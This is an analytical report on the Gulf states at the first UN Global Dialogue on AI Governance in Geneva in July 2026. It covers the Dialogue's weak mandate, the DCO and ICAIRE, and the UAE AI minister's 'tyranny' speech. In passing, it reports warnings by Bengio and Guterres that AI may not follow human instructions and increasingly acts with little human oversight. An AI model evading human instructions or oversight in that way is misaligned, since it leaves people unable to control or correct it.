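# The Gulf states at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026

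## What the Global Dialogue is and what it can decide

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a United Nations forum where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how the world should govern artificial intelligence (AI). It first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at the Palexpo convention centre in Geneva. "Governance" here covers safety rules for AI systems, technical standards, human rights, and which countries get the chips, data and skills to build these systems.

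Ministers from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) spoke on the first day. These countries make up the Gulf Cooperation Council together with Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman. Saudi Arabia and the UAE in particular have invested heavily in AI. How much the Gulf states could gain from a speech or a launch in Geneva depends on what kind of body the Dialogue is, and it is much weaker than the ceremony around it suggests.

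### Origin and mandate

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, recommended a new policy dialogue at the UN in its 2024 final report, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the event. Member states took up the idea in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that is part of the Pact for the Future. Spain and Costa Rica then steered the work on the details, and the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025.

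In that resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states set up two bodies: the Dialogue, and a Scientific Panel to supply it with evidence. They gave the Dialogue seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
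- the interoperability of different countries' approaches to governance, meaning whether they can work alongside each other
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Military AI is outside the mandate of both bodies.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. In 2026 the co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' ambassadors to the UN. Four UN bodies share the secretariat, and two of them coordinated it for the first session: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is the UN agency for digital technologies, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture.

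The organisers collected 1,532 written submissions before the meeting. The ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity building means helping countries get the skills, data, institutions and compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on) to use and govern the technology. A country with compute to offer would therefore find other governments receptive, though perhaps not campaigners and researchers.

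### The Scientific Panel and its first report

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, including one Emirati, and they serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN picked them from more than 2,600 candidates, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Under the resolution, the Panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, so it may describe problems but not tell governments what to do about them.

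The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about six weeks of writing, and presented it to the Dialogue on the opening morning. Two of its findings matter most for the Gulf. The first is that a few countries hold most of the computing power. The Panel put the United States at roughly 75% and China at 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The second is that access to AI tools does not by itself bring the benefits. Loreto Bravo, who presented the economic findings, said that a country may have the tools and still lack the data, skills and institutions to use them well.

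The Panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Bengio told delegates that there is no known technical guarantee that AI will follow human instructions, norms or laws.

### The programme, and three ways to take part

The schedule below follows the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, with its times converted to Geneva time.

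| Day | Start | Session |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 July | 08:30 | Opening ceremony |
| | 09:30 | Presentation of the Scientific Panel's report |
| | 10:30 | Governmental plenary |
| | 12:30 | Multi-stakeholder plenary |
| | 15:00 | Cluster 1, AI opportunities and implications; in parallel, cluster 2, bridging AI divides |
| Tuesday 7 July | 09:00 | Cluster 3, safe, secure and trustworthy AI; in parallel, cluster 4, human rights |
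| | 13:30 | Other AI governance initiatives |
| | 15:00 | Governmental plenary, continued |
| | 16:30 | "Dialogue of Dialogues", a closing exchange between governments and others |
| | 18:00 | Closing ceremony |

The four thematic clusters are the resolution's seven subjects in fewer boxes. Capacity and open-source AI, for instance, share the cluster on divides.

A government, or an organisation close to one, could appear in this programme in different ways, which press releases tend to blur. A plenary statement is a short speech in a state's own name. Delegations signed up for a list that set the speaking order. Ministers had three minutes; heads of state and government, and those speaking for a group of countries, had five. The microphone then switched off automatically, and it cut off the foreign minister of the Republic of Congo mid-sentence. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an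 automatic transcript of the first day's plenary, contains one such speech after another, with almost no exchange between speakers. A plenary statement is good evidence of what a government wants others to hear, but not that anybody agreed.

The thematic sessions ran longer and included some discussion. A member state and a non-governmental figure jointly chaired each one. Panellists spoke first, followed by governments and others who had registered beforehand. According to the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, the organisers wanted these sessions to produce practical ideas and possible priorities for the co-chairs' summary, so speaking in one was the most direct way to get a point into the written record. A seat on a panel also implies that the organisers wanted that person there. The panellists in the first cluster included Deemah AlYahya, secretary-general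 of the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body for the digital economy whose founders include Saudi Arabia.

The UN counted 59 side events, against 12 official sessions. Outside organisations hosted the side events, many of them at lunchtime or online. Hosts included the University of York, a working group of the German Physical Society, and a body that catalogues writing about music. The draft note gives side events a slot but states no role for them in the summary. An organisation that announces it launched something "at the UN Dialogue" may mean only that it ran a side event.

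### What the Dialogue can produce

Each Dialogue produces one document, a summary that the co-chairs write. States do not negotiate or vote on it. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and resolution 79/325 does not oblige governments to carry out, or even report on, what their ministers promise there. The summary is weak even by the standards of soft law (principles, guidance and voluntary tools that no court or regulator enforces), because it records what two ambassadors took from the discussion.

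The UN says it deliberately chose not to have a negotiated text, so that every country could take part on an equal footing and shared understanding could build from year to year. The argument has some merit, since negotiating a text might well have kept some governments away or taken up the two days. But without one, governments also have to give up very little to take part.

The second Dialogue, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will involve something closer to negotiation. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result feeds into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the Panel continue. For now, the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, as participants pointed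 out in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. A state that wants influence, and not just visibility, has more to gain from the co-chairs' consultations than it had from the Geneva meeting.

### How the major powers approached it

The United States opposed global governance of AI well before July. It voiced its opposition in the Security Council the day before the UN formally launched the Dialogue in September 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In February 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Washington instead offered its allies American technology, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and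 Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By June a State Department official was slightly more open to cooperation, opposing global standards but seeing value in coordination on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

The United States attended the Dialogue at working level, and a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Less than two weeks earlier, the State Department had hosted a summit for Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, where 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement on AI and growth. Governments evidently did not feel they had to choose between the two. El Salvador joined Pax Silica at that summit, and its vice-president spoke approvingly of this at the Dialogue,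 which another Salvadoran was co-chairing.

China sent its minister of industry and information technology, who called the UN the primary channel for global AI governance and offered developing countries open-source models and help building capacity. China was also building its own channel. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

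Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official but not a commissioner, spoke for the European Union. He asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Developing countries spoke as a bloc through the Group of 77 and China, to which all six Gulf states belong. Uruguay's representative, delivering the group's statement, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for capacity building to become a permanent, funded part of international cooperation. The Gulf ministers could therefore take an unusual position, because their states belong to the developing countries' bloc and can afford to pay for some of what it requested.

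### Who came

Attendance counts differ by more than a thousand. On the opening morning Tammsaar welcomed "nearly 4,000" participants, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that more than 4,000 people had registered. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. The UN's later figures are lower: over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including six heads of state and government and more than 60 ministers. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same totals. The higher numbers probably count registrations and the lower ones attendance, though none of these sources explains the gap.

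All 193 UN member states were invited, but on the lower count at least 30 sent no delegation. Guterres's line that 193 nations were stepping through the door together therefore overstated attendance.

### The Secretary-General's agenda

Guterres's opening speech came closest to giving the meeting an agenda with demands. He drew three warnings from the Panel's scientific findings. On speed, he said that AI had reached a billion people in two years, while the internet took 15, and that AI systems now write code and act online with less and less human oversight. On power, he said that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing capacity, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, and that this concentration gets harder to undo the longer governments wait. On truth, he said that AI-generated lies can now persuade as well as the truth, and that people can dismiss authentic evidence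 as fake.

Then he set out four priorities. On safety, he wanted common baselines and testing methods for the most advanced systems, and he called for an AI Child Safety Pledge. Under the pledge, companies would test any system a child can access, keep it from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person. On human rights, he asked for red lines. UN Geneva's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes him as saying that in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide".

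On capacity, he said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was negligible by comparison. More than 20 states had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network, and he promised proposals for a Global Fund for AI. His final priority was environmental transparency. He wanted every major AI company to disclose its carbon, water and land use, and to run all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

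A rich state that plans to build data centres can easily answer the call for capacity with investment and offers of partnership. The transparency demand is more awkward for it. Guterres addressed that demand to companies, but they would need a source of renewable power and water, and the Gulf is short of water. His appeals on safety and rights would test whether a government accepts outside scrutiny of its own use of AI.

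He also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that kill without human control, while acknowledging that the Dialogue deals only with civilian AI.

### The other summit in the same building

Much of the confusion about who said what in Geneva comes from the AI for Good Global Summit, a separate event with its own registration that the ITU ran at Palexpo from 7 to 10 July. The ITU organises the summit with some 50 other UN bodies and the Swiss government, and the 2026 programme covered the security of AI agents, testing, deepfakes and energy demand. A new AI for Good Global Commission, which includes heads of state and chief executives from companies such as Nvidia and Amazon, held its first meeting there on 8 July. A third event, the annual forum of the World Summit on the Information Society, ran in Geneva from 6 to 10 July.

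Some Gulf press reports treat the Dialogue and the AI for Good summit as one event. Official sources also blur the two. The EU's diplomatic service put its account of the Dialogue under a headline about AI for Good, and UN Geneva's timeline lists both events together under 6 and 7 July. The date is usually enough to tell them apart. A speech or launch on 8 July or later did not happen at the Dialogue, even if a press release places it there. Both events were running at Palexpo on 7 July, so for that day only the programme shows which event a speech or launch belonged to.

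## How the UAE and Saudi Arabia gained a place in UN talks on AI, 2017 to June 2026

Saudi Arabia and the UAE reached the Dialogue by different routes. The UAE appointed a minister for AI early, and Emirati officials then took seats and speaking slots at events others organised. Saudi Arabia did some of this too, but it relied more on organisations it set up, or helped set up, in Riyadh. Five of the six Gulf states, all but the UAE, belong to the largest of these, the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO).

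### The UAE's minister, regulator and trade envoy

The UAE created the post of minister of state for artificial intelligence in October 2017 and gave it to Omar Sultan Al Olama, who still held it in July 2026. Few governments had anyone comparable in 2017, which made him an obvious choice when the UN began looking for officials who knew the subject. In October 2023 Guterres appointed him to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which later recommended the Dialogue. Guterres also appointed Latifa al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist who sat in the kingdom's consultative assembly. Both were members while the body developed the idea, but members served in a personal capacity and produced a collective report, so neither government can fairly claim the recommendation as its own.

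The UAE's next role came through the ITU. On 10 July 2025, Majed Al Mesmar, head of the UAE's telecommunications regulator, co-chaired the AI Governance Dialogue with Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). This event was one day of that year's AI for Good summit and was separate from the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly had not yet created.

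The ITU's Tomas Lamanauskas introduced Al Mesmar by praising the UAE's long service to the agency, and said he thought the country held the "unrivaled" honour of having hosted all of the ITU's statutory conferences. This suggests that the UAE got the seat more for its years of hosting meetings than for anything it had proposed on AI. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) shows that Al Mesmar then spoke for less than three minutes. He promised that the co-chairs would listen and report back with recommendations, but he did not set out an Emirati position. The co-chairs were to lead a closed discussion among 220 experts and policymakers over lunch. A co-chair in this format can influence what goes into the summary, as at the Global Dialogue a year later.

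The UAE sent its minister of foreign trade, Thani Al Zeyoudi, to the UN's launch of the Global Dialogue in New York in September 2025. The organisers had invited the UAE to present AI for Development, an initiative it runs with Bhutan, and Al Zeyoudi appeared alongside Bhutan's prime minister, Tshering Tobgay. He said the partnership had already "unlocked solutions" in public services, agriculture, healthcare, finance and education, according to *UAE champions responsible, inclusive AI governance during landmark AI Global Dialogue* (2025), a report by the UAE's state news agency carried in the newspaper Aletihad. The report gave no figures for what the two countries had built or spent.

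Al Zeyoudi also called for "a strong enabling environment that accelerates innovation, alongside guardrails to mitigate the risks", which almost any government could endorse. The choice of a trade minister and a small partner country is more informative, because it presented the UAE as a supplier of AI to states that cannot build their own.

### SDAIA and the founding of the DCO

Saudi Arabia began two years after the UAE. King Salman created the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) by royal decree in August 2019, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to InDiplomacy's *SDAIA spearheads Kingdom's rise in global AI governance bodies*. SDAIA carries out the national data and AI strategy, and its president, Abdullah Alghamdi, speaks for Saudi Arabia at international AI meetings. Because the crown prince is the country's de facto ruler, SDAIA has more political weight at home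 than a technical regulator normally would.

Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, Kuwait, Jordan and Pakistan founded the DCO fifteen months later, in November 2020, as an organisation for the digital economy in general. AI became prominent in its work only afterwards. The DCO came under the communications ministry, not SDAIA. The communications minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, chaired its first ministerial meeting in April 2021, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia Elected President Of Digital Cooperation Organization* (2021). The members there gave Saudi Arabia the presidency and appointed a Saudi, Deemah AlYahya, as secretary-general. Nigeria and Oman joined at the same time, and the DCO also called them founding members. Qatar joined in September 2023, according to its Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Qatar Bolsters Its Global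 Digital Footprint by Joining the Digital Cooperation Organization* (2023).

### Who belongs to the DCO

The DCO's own list settles the question of Emirati membership. A footnote to the Digital Cooperation Organization's *Kuwait Declaration* (2026), which ministers adopted at the organisation's annual assembly in February 2026, names all 16 members:

| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Gulf | Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia |
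| Elsewhere in Asia | Bangladesh, Jordan, Pakistan |
| Africa | Djibouti, The Gambia, Ghana, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Europe | Cyprus, Greece |

The UAE is not a member of the Digital Cooperation Organization, and it was not among the 15 countries that attended as guests, which included China, Mexico and El Salvador. In August 2026 the organization announced that its Council had approved eight candidates for membership, including Syria, Kenya and Kazakhstan but not the UAE (Digital Cooperation Organization, 2026).

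None of this explains why the UAE is not in the DCO. It may see little use in a Riyadh-based organisation when it already gets invited to UN events without one, and it competes with Saudi Arabia for much of the same business. Without the UAE, the DCO cannot speak for the Gulf as a whole, and a DCO launch in Geneva is not on the UAE's behalf. All six Gulf states belong to the Gulf Cooperation Council, which attended the February assembly as one of several outside organisations.

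### How the DCO works

Cyprus ratified the DCO's founding Charter in 2023, and its Official Gazette printed the full text in *Ο περί του Καταστατικού Χάρτη του Οργανισμού Ψηφιακής Συνεργασίας (Κυρωτικός) Νόμος* (2023). The DCO's highest authority is a Council of communications ministers, which meets at least once a year. Each member has one vote. A unanimous decision on a matter of substance binds all members, but if only a majority supports it, members who did not support it are free to ignore it. The Council must also be unanimous to admit a member, amend the Charter or set what each member pays.

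Neither Saudi Arabia nor any other member can therefore impose policy on the other 15. Members have also sometimes been slow to commit themselves. Bahrain signed the Charter in Manama on 23 November 2020, but its Official Gazette published the ratifying law, *قانون رقم (9) لسنة 2025 بالتصديق على ميثاق تأسيس منظمة التعاون الرقمي* (2025), only in March 2025. Under the Charter, decisions that the Council took in the meantime do not apply to a late ratifier until it consents to them.

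The secretariat does the day-to-day work. The Digital Cooperation Organization's *The DCO Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists four functions: providing data and research, advising members, supporting projects, and advocating for members in international discussions. Much of the output is reports, toolkits and training schemes. One toolkit assesses how ready a government is to adopt AI and recommends next steps. Its web portal was running in eight member countries by February 2026. Individual members also "champion" projects. Saudi Arabia took on a centre for generative AI and a platform for sharing government software, while Bahrain leads a scheme that would let one country host another's data under agreed legal protections.

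#### Who pays

Bahrain pays the Digital Cooperation Organisation (DCO) $50,000 a year, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain set to ratify Digital Cooperation Organisation charter*. If all 16 members paid the same, the DCO would collect $800,000, or less than $11,000 for each of the 75 people it employed at the end of 2024. That would not cover salaries, so either some members pay far more than Bahrain or the DCO has other income.

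Both are probably true. The DCO had 62 observers by February 2026, including companies, charities and international organisations, and some observers and partners help to fund particular projects, according to the UN Office for South-South Cooperation's *Digital Cooperation Organization*. Saudi Arabia is the likeliest source of the rest of the money, since it is the host and the largest economy among the members. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not from a published Saudi contribution. It is consistent with the annual report, according to which Saudi Arabia reviewed the DCO's 2023 accounts alongside an outside auditor and gave the secretariat a statement of endorsement. The DCO presents that review as independent, though Saudi Arabia's role as host leaves room for doubt.

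#### Who leads

The Council's presidency rotates every year. Jordan held it in 2024, Kuwait in 2025 and Pakistan in 2026, and Saudi Arabia will take it again in 2027. Most of the other posts of influence change hands less often. The Charter fixes the permanent headquarters in Riyadh and makes the Saudi government the depositary, which keeps the original treaty and receives ratifications. AlYahya won reappointment for 2026 to 2029, her last term under the Charter's limit of two.

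Saudi Arabia also chairs the Executive Committee for 2026, with Djibouti, Ghana, Kuwait, Morocco, Pakistan and Rwanda as the other members. The committee oversees the work plan and guides priorities between assemblies, according to Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations. Binding decisions in the DCO need unanimity, so the people who draft proposals and choose what to work on have a good deal of influence, and many of them are Saudi or work in Riyadh. This makes the DCO a useful channel for Saudi diplomacy, though it is not a Saudi agency and some of its initiatives plainly came from other members.

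#### Its route into the UN

The DCO has used its members' seats at the UN to take part in negotiations where it has no vote. In 2023 Bahrain, Cyprus, Pakistan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia launched a Group of Friends for Digital Cooperation in New York, an informal group of states that coordinate on the subject. The group became active in 2024 during the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. The DCO's secretariat held more than ten consultations on successive drafts with its members and other intergovernmental organisations. After governments adopted the Compact that September, AlYahya addressed the General Assembly as an observer, a first for the DCO.

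The annual report describes this activity but identifies no wording in the Compact that the DCO changed. The organisation did clearly become better known at the UN. By the time the UN was choosing panellists for Geneva, AlYahya had been speaking about the "AI and computing divide" in UN meetings for nearly two years, and Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were co-chairing a larger Group of Friends.

### The Riyadh declaration and the talk of a treaty

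The DCO adopted its first joint text on AI in September 2022. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* reported that the organization's eleven members at the time adopted the Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration at Saudi Arabia's second Global AI Summit. The Gulf signatories were Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Saudi Arabia. Qatar had not yet joined the DCO.

The Digital Cooperation Organization (2022) set out the seven pillars of the declaration in a press release that SDAIA distributed:

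- closing the digital divide
- empowering underprivileged communities
- promoting digital development
- ensuring fairness and non-discrimination
- driving innovation in AI
- combating climate change with AI
- international cooperation

Members also agreed on areas for action, such as teaching people about AI, improving digital infrastructure and adopting ethical guidelines. Most of this concerns spreading AI and its benefits. Only the fairness pillar and the related action on ethical guidelines would restrain how anybody uses AI, and no pillar deals with the safety of advanced systems. That was not unusual in 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. But the DCO later based the Guidebook it launched in Geneva on this declaration, so the emphasis on development continued after safety had become a much higher priority.

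At the DCO's assembly in Kuwait in February 2026, Bahrain urged negotiations on an international AI treaty and offered the organisation as a neutral place to hold them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global leaders warn AI is outpacing policy at DCO summit* (2026). *Bahrain participates in Digital Cooperation Organisation 5th General Assembly* (2026), from the kingdom's Ministry of Transportation and Telecommunications, confirms that Bahrain supports such a treaty. AlYahya then spoke as if the talks had begun, crediting member states with "initiating negotiations toward an AI Treaty", according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus positioned as EU gateway at DCO general assembly in Kuwait* (2026).

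The declaration that those states adopted does not contain the word "treaty". Ministers noted "with appreciation" an initiative that Bahrain "wishes to explore with the DCO" on international collaboration for "AI global prosperity", which is how diplomats acknowledge a proposal without accepting it. By contrast, they endorsed the Guidebook by name. The 16 governments evidently found it easier to agree on a practical manual than on a binding agreement.

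### ICAIRE and the network of AI centres

ICAIRE, the International Center for AI Research and Ethics, gave Saudi Arabia a link with UNESCO, a UN agency. Accounts date its origin to either 2023 or 2024 because they refer to different steps. In July 2023, the Saudi cabinet made the decision that led to the centre. It became a UNESCO Category 2 centre in September 2024, with an announcement at the third Global AI Summit in Riyadh, according to InDiplomacy's account of Saudi Press Agency reports. The OECD's *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, gives 2024 as the start year.

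A Category 2 centre works under UNESCO's auspices in UNESCO's fields, but it is not part of UNESCO, and the host country normally pays for it. ICAIRE's job is to promote research, training and policy advice in line with UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The OECD entry describes ICAIRE as having its own legal personality and financial and administrative independence, and also lists SDAIA as the responsible organisation. Both can be formally true, but when SDAIA and ICAIRE appear on a programme as two partners, it would be a mistake to count them as two separate endorsements.

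On 23 September 2025 Saudi Arabia, Kenya and ICAIRE held an event beside the General Assembly in New York to promote a global network of centres for AI capacity building. The event, which the UN's technology office supported, built on a report by Guterres on voluntary ways to finance such work. Under the plan described in Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*, governments would set up or nominate centres, and the UN would help to coordinate them and bring in contributions from companies, universities and other states.

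The first six candidates were:

- ICAIRE
- a governance centre at Fudan University in China
- the African Institute for Capacity Development in Kenya
- the Indian Institute of Technology Madras
- a planned international AI centre in Kazakhstan
- the University of the West Indies' AI innovation centre

Cisco, Oracle and the online WorldQuant University offered to help with training. The governments themselves committed only to "exploring" setting up centres. Saudi Arabia and Kenya also wanted a draft charter for the network in time for the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

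Guterres nevertheless included the network in his opening speech at the Dialogue. Saudi Arabia was only partly responsible, because the proposal was based on the UN's own work and Kenya was an equal host. But few of the kingdom's other efforts led so directly from a Saudi event to the Secretary-General's agenda in Geneva. The network also requires little new work from Saudi Arabia, which is contributing a centre it had already built for other reasons.

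At the New Delhi summit, Alghamdi announced that Saudi Arabia had joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group of more than 40 members, hosted by the OECD, that works on the responsible use of AI. InDiplomacy calls Saudi Arabia the first Arab country to join, which would mean the UAE had not. It also reports Alghamdi's statement that the kingdom ranks third in the world for contributions to the OECD's AI policy observatory, with more than 60 policies submitted. The ranking is weak evidence that other countries are copying Saudi policy, because it measures how much a government submits. The entry on ICAIRE, for example, came from a national contact point.

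In April 2026 SDAIA presented what it called the Saudi model of AI regulation to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development in Geneva, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Showcases Saudi Arabia's AI Governance Model at UN Session in Geneva*.

### The statements of June 2026

Both countries spoke on 19 June 2026 at a General Assembly session in New York with the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel. Saudi Arabia's UN ambassador, Abdulaziz Alwasil, delivered a statement for the Arab Group, the members of the Arab League at the UN (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia urges responsible AI governance at UN*, 2026). The UAE then aligned itself with that statement and with Uruguay's for the Group of 77 and China, and added "a small number of points" that neither statement had covered.

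The table below compares the Arab Group statement, as reported in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, with the full text of the Emirati statement from the UAE Mission to the UN. A gap in the middle column may therefore mean that Okaz left something out.

| Subject | Saudi Arabia, for the Arab Group | The UAE, for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs AI | States play the central role in any future mechanism, and each keeps the right to set its own policy | Adds nothing |
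| The Scientific Panel | Welcomes its creation | Praises its drafting process, asks about the contents of its report and promises support for follow-up |
| Development | Capacity building, transfer of knowledge and technology, support for research, a narrower digital divide | More opportunities from AI for development |
| Ethics and rights | Ethical frameworks that protect privacy and human rights, with regard for cultural particularities and social values | The rights of women, children and people with disabilities |
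| Risks | Misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks | Safety and responsible use in general; harm to progress on climate |
| Energy and water | No mention | Sustainable data centres, water recycling and renewable power |
| Humanitarian work | No mention | Asks whether the Panel will cover it, including use by the UN itself |

The UAE's statement does not contradict the Arab Group's. The UAE endorsed the group's statement before adding to it, so it accepted the references to national sovereignty and to cultural particularities and social values, though it did not repeat them. The second reference leaves each government room to decide how far human rights should limit its own use of AI. The Emirati list of women, children and people with disabilities does not include that qualification, but it does not withdraw it either.

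The two statements differ in purpose. Saudi Arabia was speaking for 22 countries, some of them very poor, and had to stick to what all of them could support. Its statement is therefore a poor guide to what Riyadh itself wants, though a group's spokesman usually has some say over the draft. The UAE could leave the shared demands to the two groups and use its own time for questions and for things it wanted to be associated with. It mentioned that it would co-host the UN Water Conference with Senegal in Abu Dhabi in December. It also said it was "very proud" that an Emirati, Tuka AlHanai, was working on the Panel, although she does not represent the UAE there.

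In its June text, the UAE said that AI might set back climate action and asked whether the Panel would deal with the power and water that data centres need. It raised the subject even though it is building large data centres in a hot, dry country. It asked the scientists for more detail on the problem but did not offer figures for its own data centres. Less than three weeks later, Guterres called on companies to disclose how much power and water their data centres use.

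## What the UAE's AI minister said in Geneva

Omar Sultan Al Olama spoke for the UAE in the governmental plenary on Monday 6 July. Two Emirati accounts of his speech have almost nothing in common. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that he warned AI could become tyrannical. WAM, the state news agency, reported a speech about how the UAE government uses AI and how the world should govern it. The United Nations transcript of the plenary supports The National's account.

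The transcript is automatic and contains errors, such as "Al-Zawahiri" for the Saudi minister Al-Swaha, so single words may be wrong. But Al Olama's passage has no visible gaps, and at just under 500 words it is about as long as a speaker can manage in the three minutes ministers had.

### The argument about tyranny

Al Olama spent the first third of his time on the UAE's record. He said that the country manages 80 ports and 10% of global trade, and that it appointed the first AI minister and founded the first institution for higher education in AI. He also said that its rate of AI "diffusion", which measures how many people use AI, is 70%, among the highest in the world. The National cites Microsoft's AI Economy Institute as the source for the UAE's lead in adoption.

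He argued that people are called merciful or tyrannical because of the decisions they make, and that AI agents can be called the same now that they make decisions too. He said governments have to shape the technology so that it does not become a tyrant, and borrowed three safeguards from the theory of government: separation of power, decentralisation and an independent judiciary.

Al Olama stretched the analogy to separation of powers. In a constitution, the term means that a legislature, an executive and courts can each block the others. He used it to mean that many people, not just a few, should have access to AI. But a chatbot's users have no say in how its developer trains it and cannot stop the developer from withdrawing it.

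On decentralisation, the minister said that the UAE is investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America. New data centres there would put the machines in more places, but control over them would spread only if local governments or companies owned them or had a guaranteed right to use them. A speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charity, made a similar point about aid later that day. He said that a health ministry's funders have paid for "access, not capability" if the ministry runs a foreign model on a foreign cloud.

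### What an international judiciary for AI could be

Al Olama gave one sentence to the third safeguard, an independent judiciary. He wanted it so that institutions like the UN could shape AI and be "the custodians of where it takes us". It is unclear whether he meant a court, because the UN's main bodies are political and a judiciary is supposed to be independent of politics. He may have meant only that strong international institutions should watch over AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* reported a call for "independent judicial mechanisms to oversee AI governance across borders", which is much more specific than what he said.

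If he did mean a court, one option is the existing International Court of Justice. It hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so nobody could bring an AI company before it. The General Assembly could ask it for an advisory opinion, for example on what a state owes its neighbours when a company on its territory releases a dangerous model. That would need no new treaty, but the opinion would not be binding.

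Governments could create a new tribunal with power over companies by treaty, but they would first have to agree on the law it would apply. That looks unlikely while the United States rejects global governance of AI outright. Arbitration would be easier to set up. A government buying an AI system could agree with the supplier that outside arbitrators will settle any dispute. But that agreement would bind only those who sign it, and would do little for members of the public harmed by the system.

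Al Olama did not say who could sue, whom they could sue, or under what law. WAM's reports of the speech do not mention a judiciary, and the UAE's statement in New York in June contained no such proposal. Other speakers in the same plenary were more concrete. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said voluntary principles were not enough and asked for rules that inspectors can audit and "remedies that can be accessed". Among the Gulf states, Bahrain has come closer to the subject by calling for an AI treaty, since a court needs some law to apply.

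### What each press account left out

WAM published its report on 9 July, three days after the speech. Aletihad's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026) carried the English version, and the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan (2026) carried a longer one in Arabic. The table compares the accounts.

| Point | UN transcript | The National | WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ports, trade, the first AI minister | Yes | No | No |
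| AI as merciful or tyrannical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Access for the many | Yes | Yes | No |
| Infrastructure across the world | Yes, citing Emirati investment | Yes, without the investment | No |
| An independent judiciary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attitude to the future | Optimistic | "Cautiously optimistic" | No |
| Greetings from the UAE's president | No | No | Yes |
| Agentic AI in 50% of government operations | No | No | Yes |
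| An AI system for drafting laws | No | No | Yes |
| Governing impact and outcomes | No | No | Yes |

The National left out the ports and the investments, which made the speech sound more disinterested than it was, because the minister's plea for wider access came with a sales pitch. The newspaper also added the caution to his optimism. WAM left out his whole argument about tyranny.

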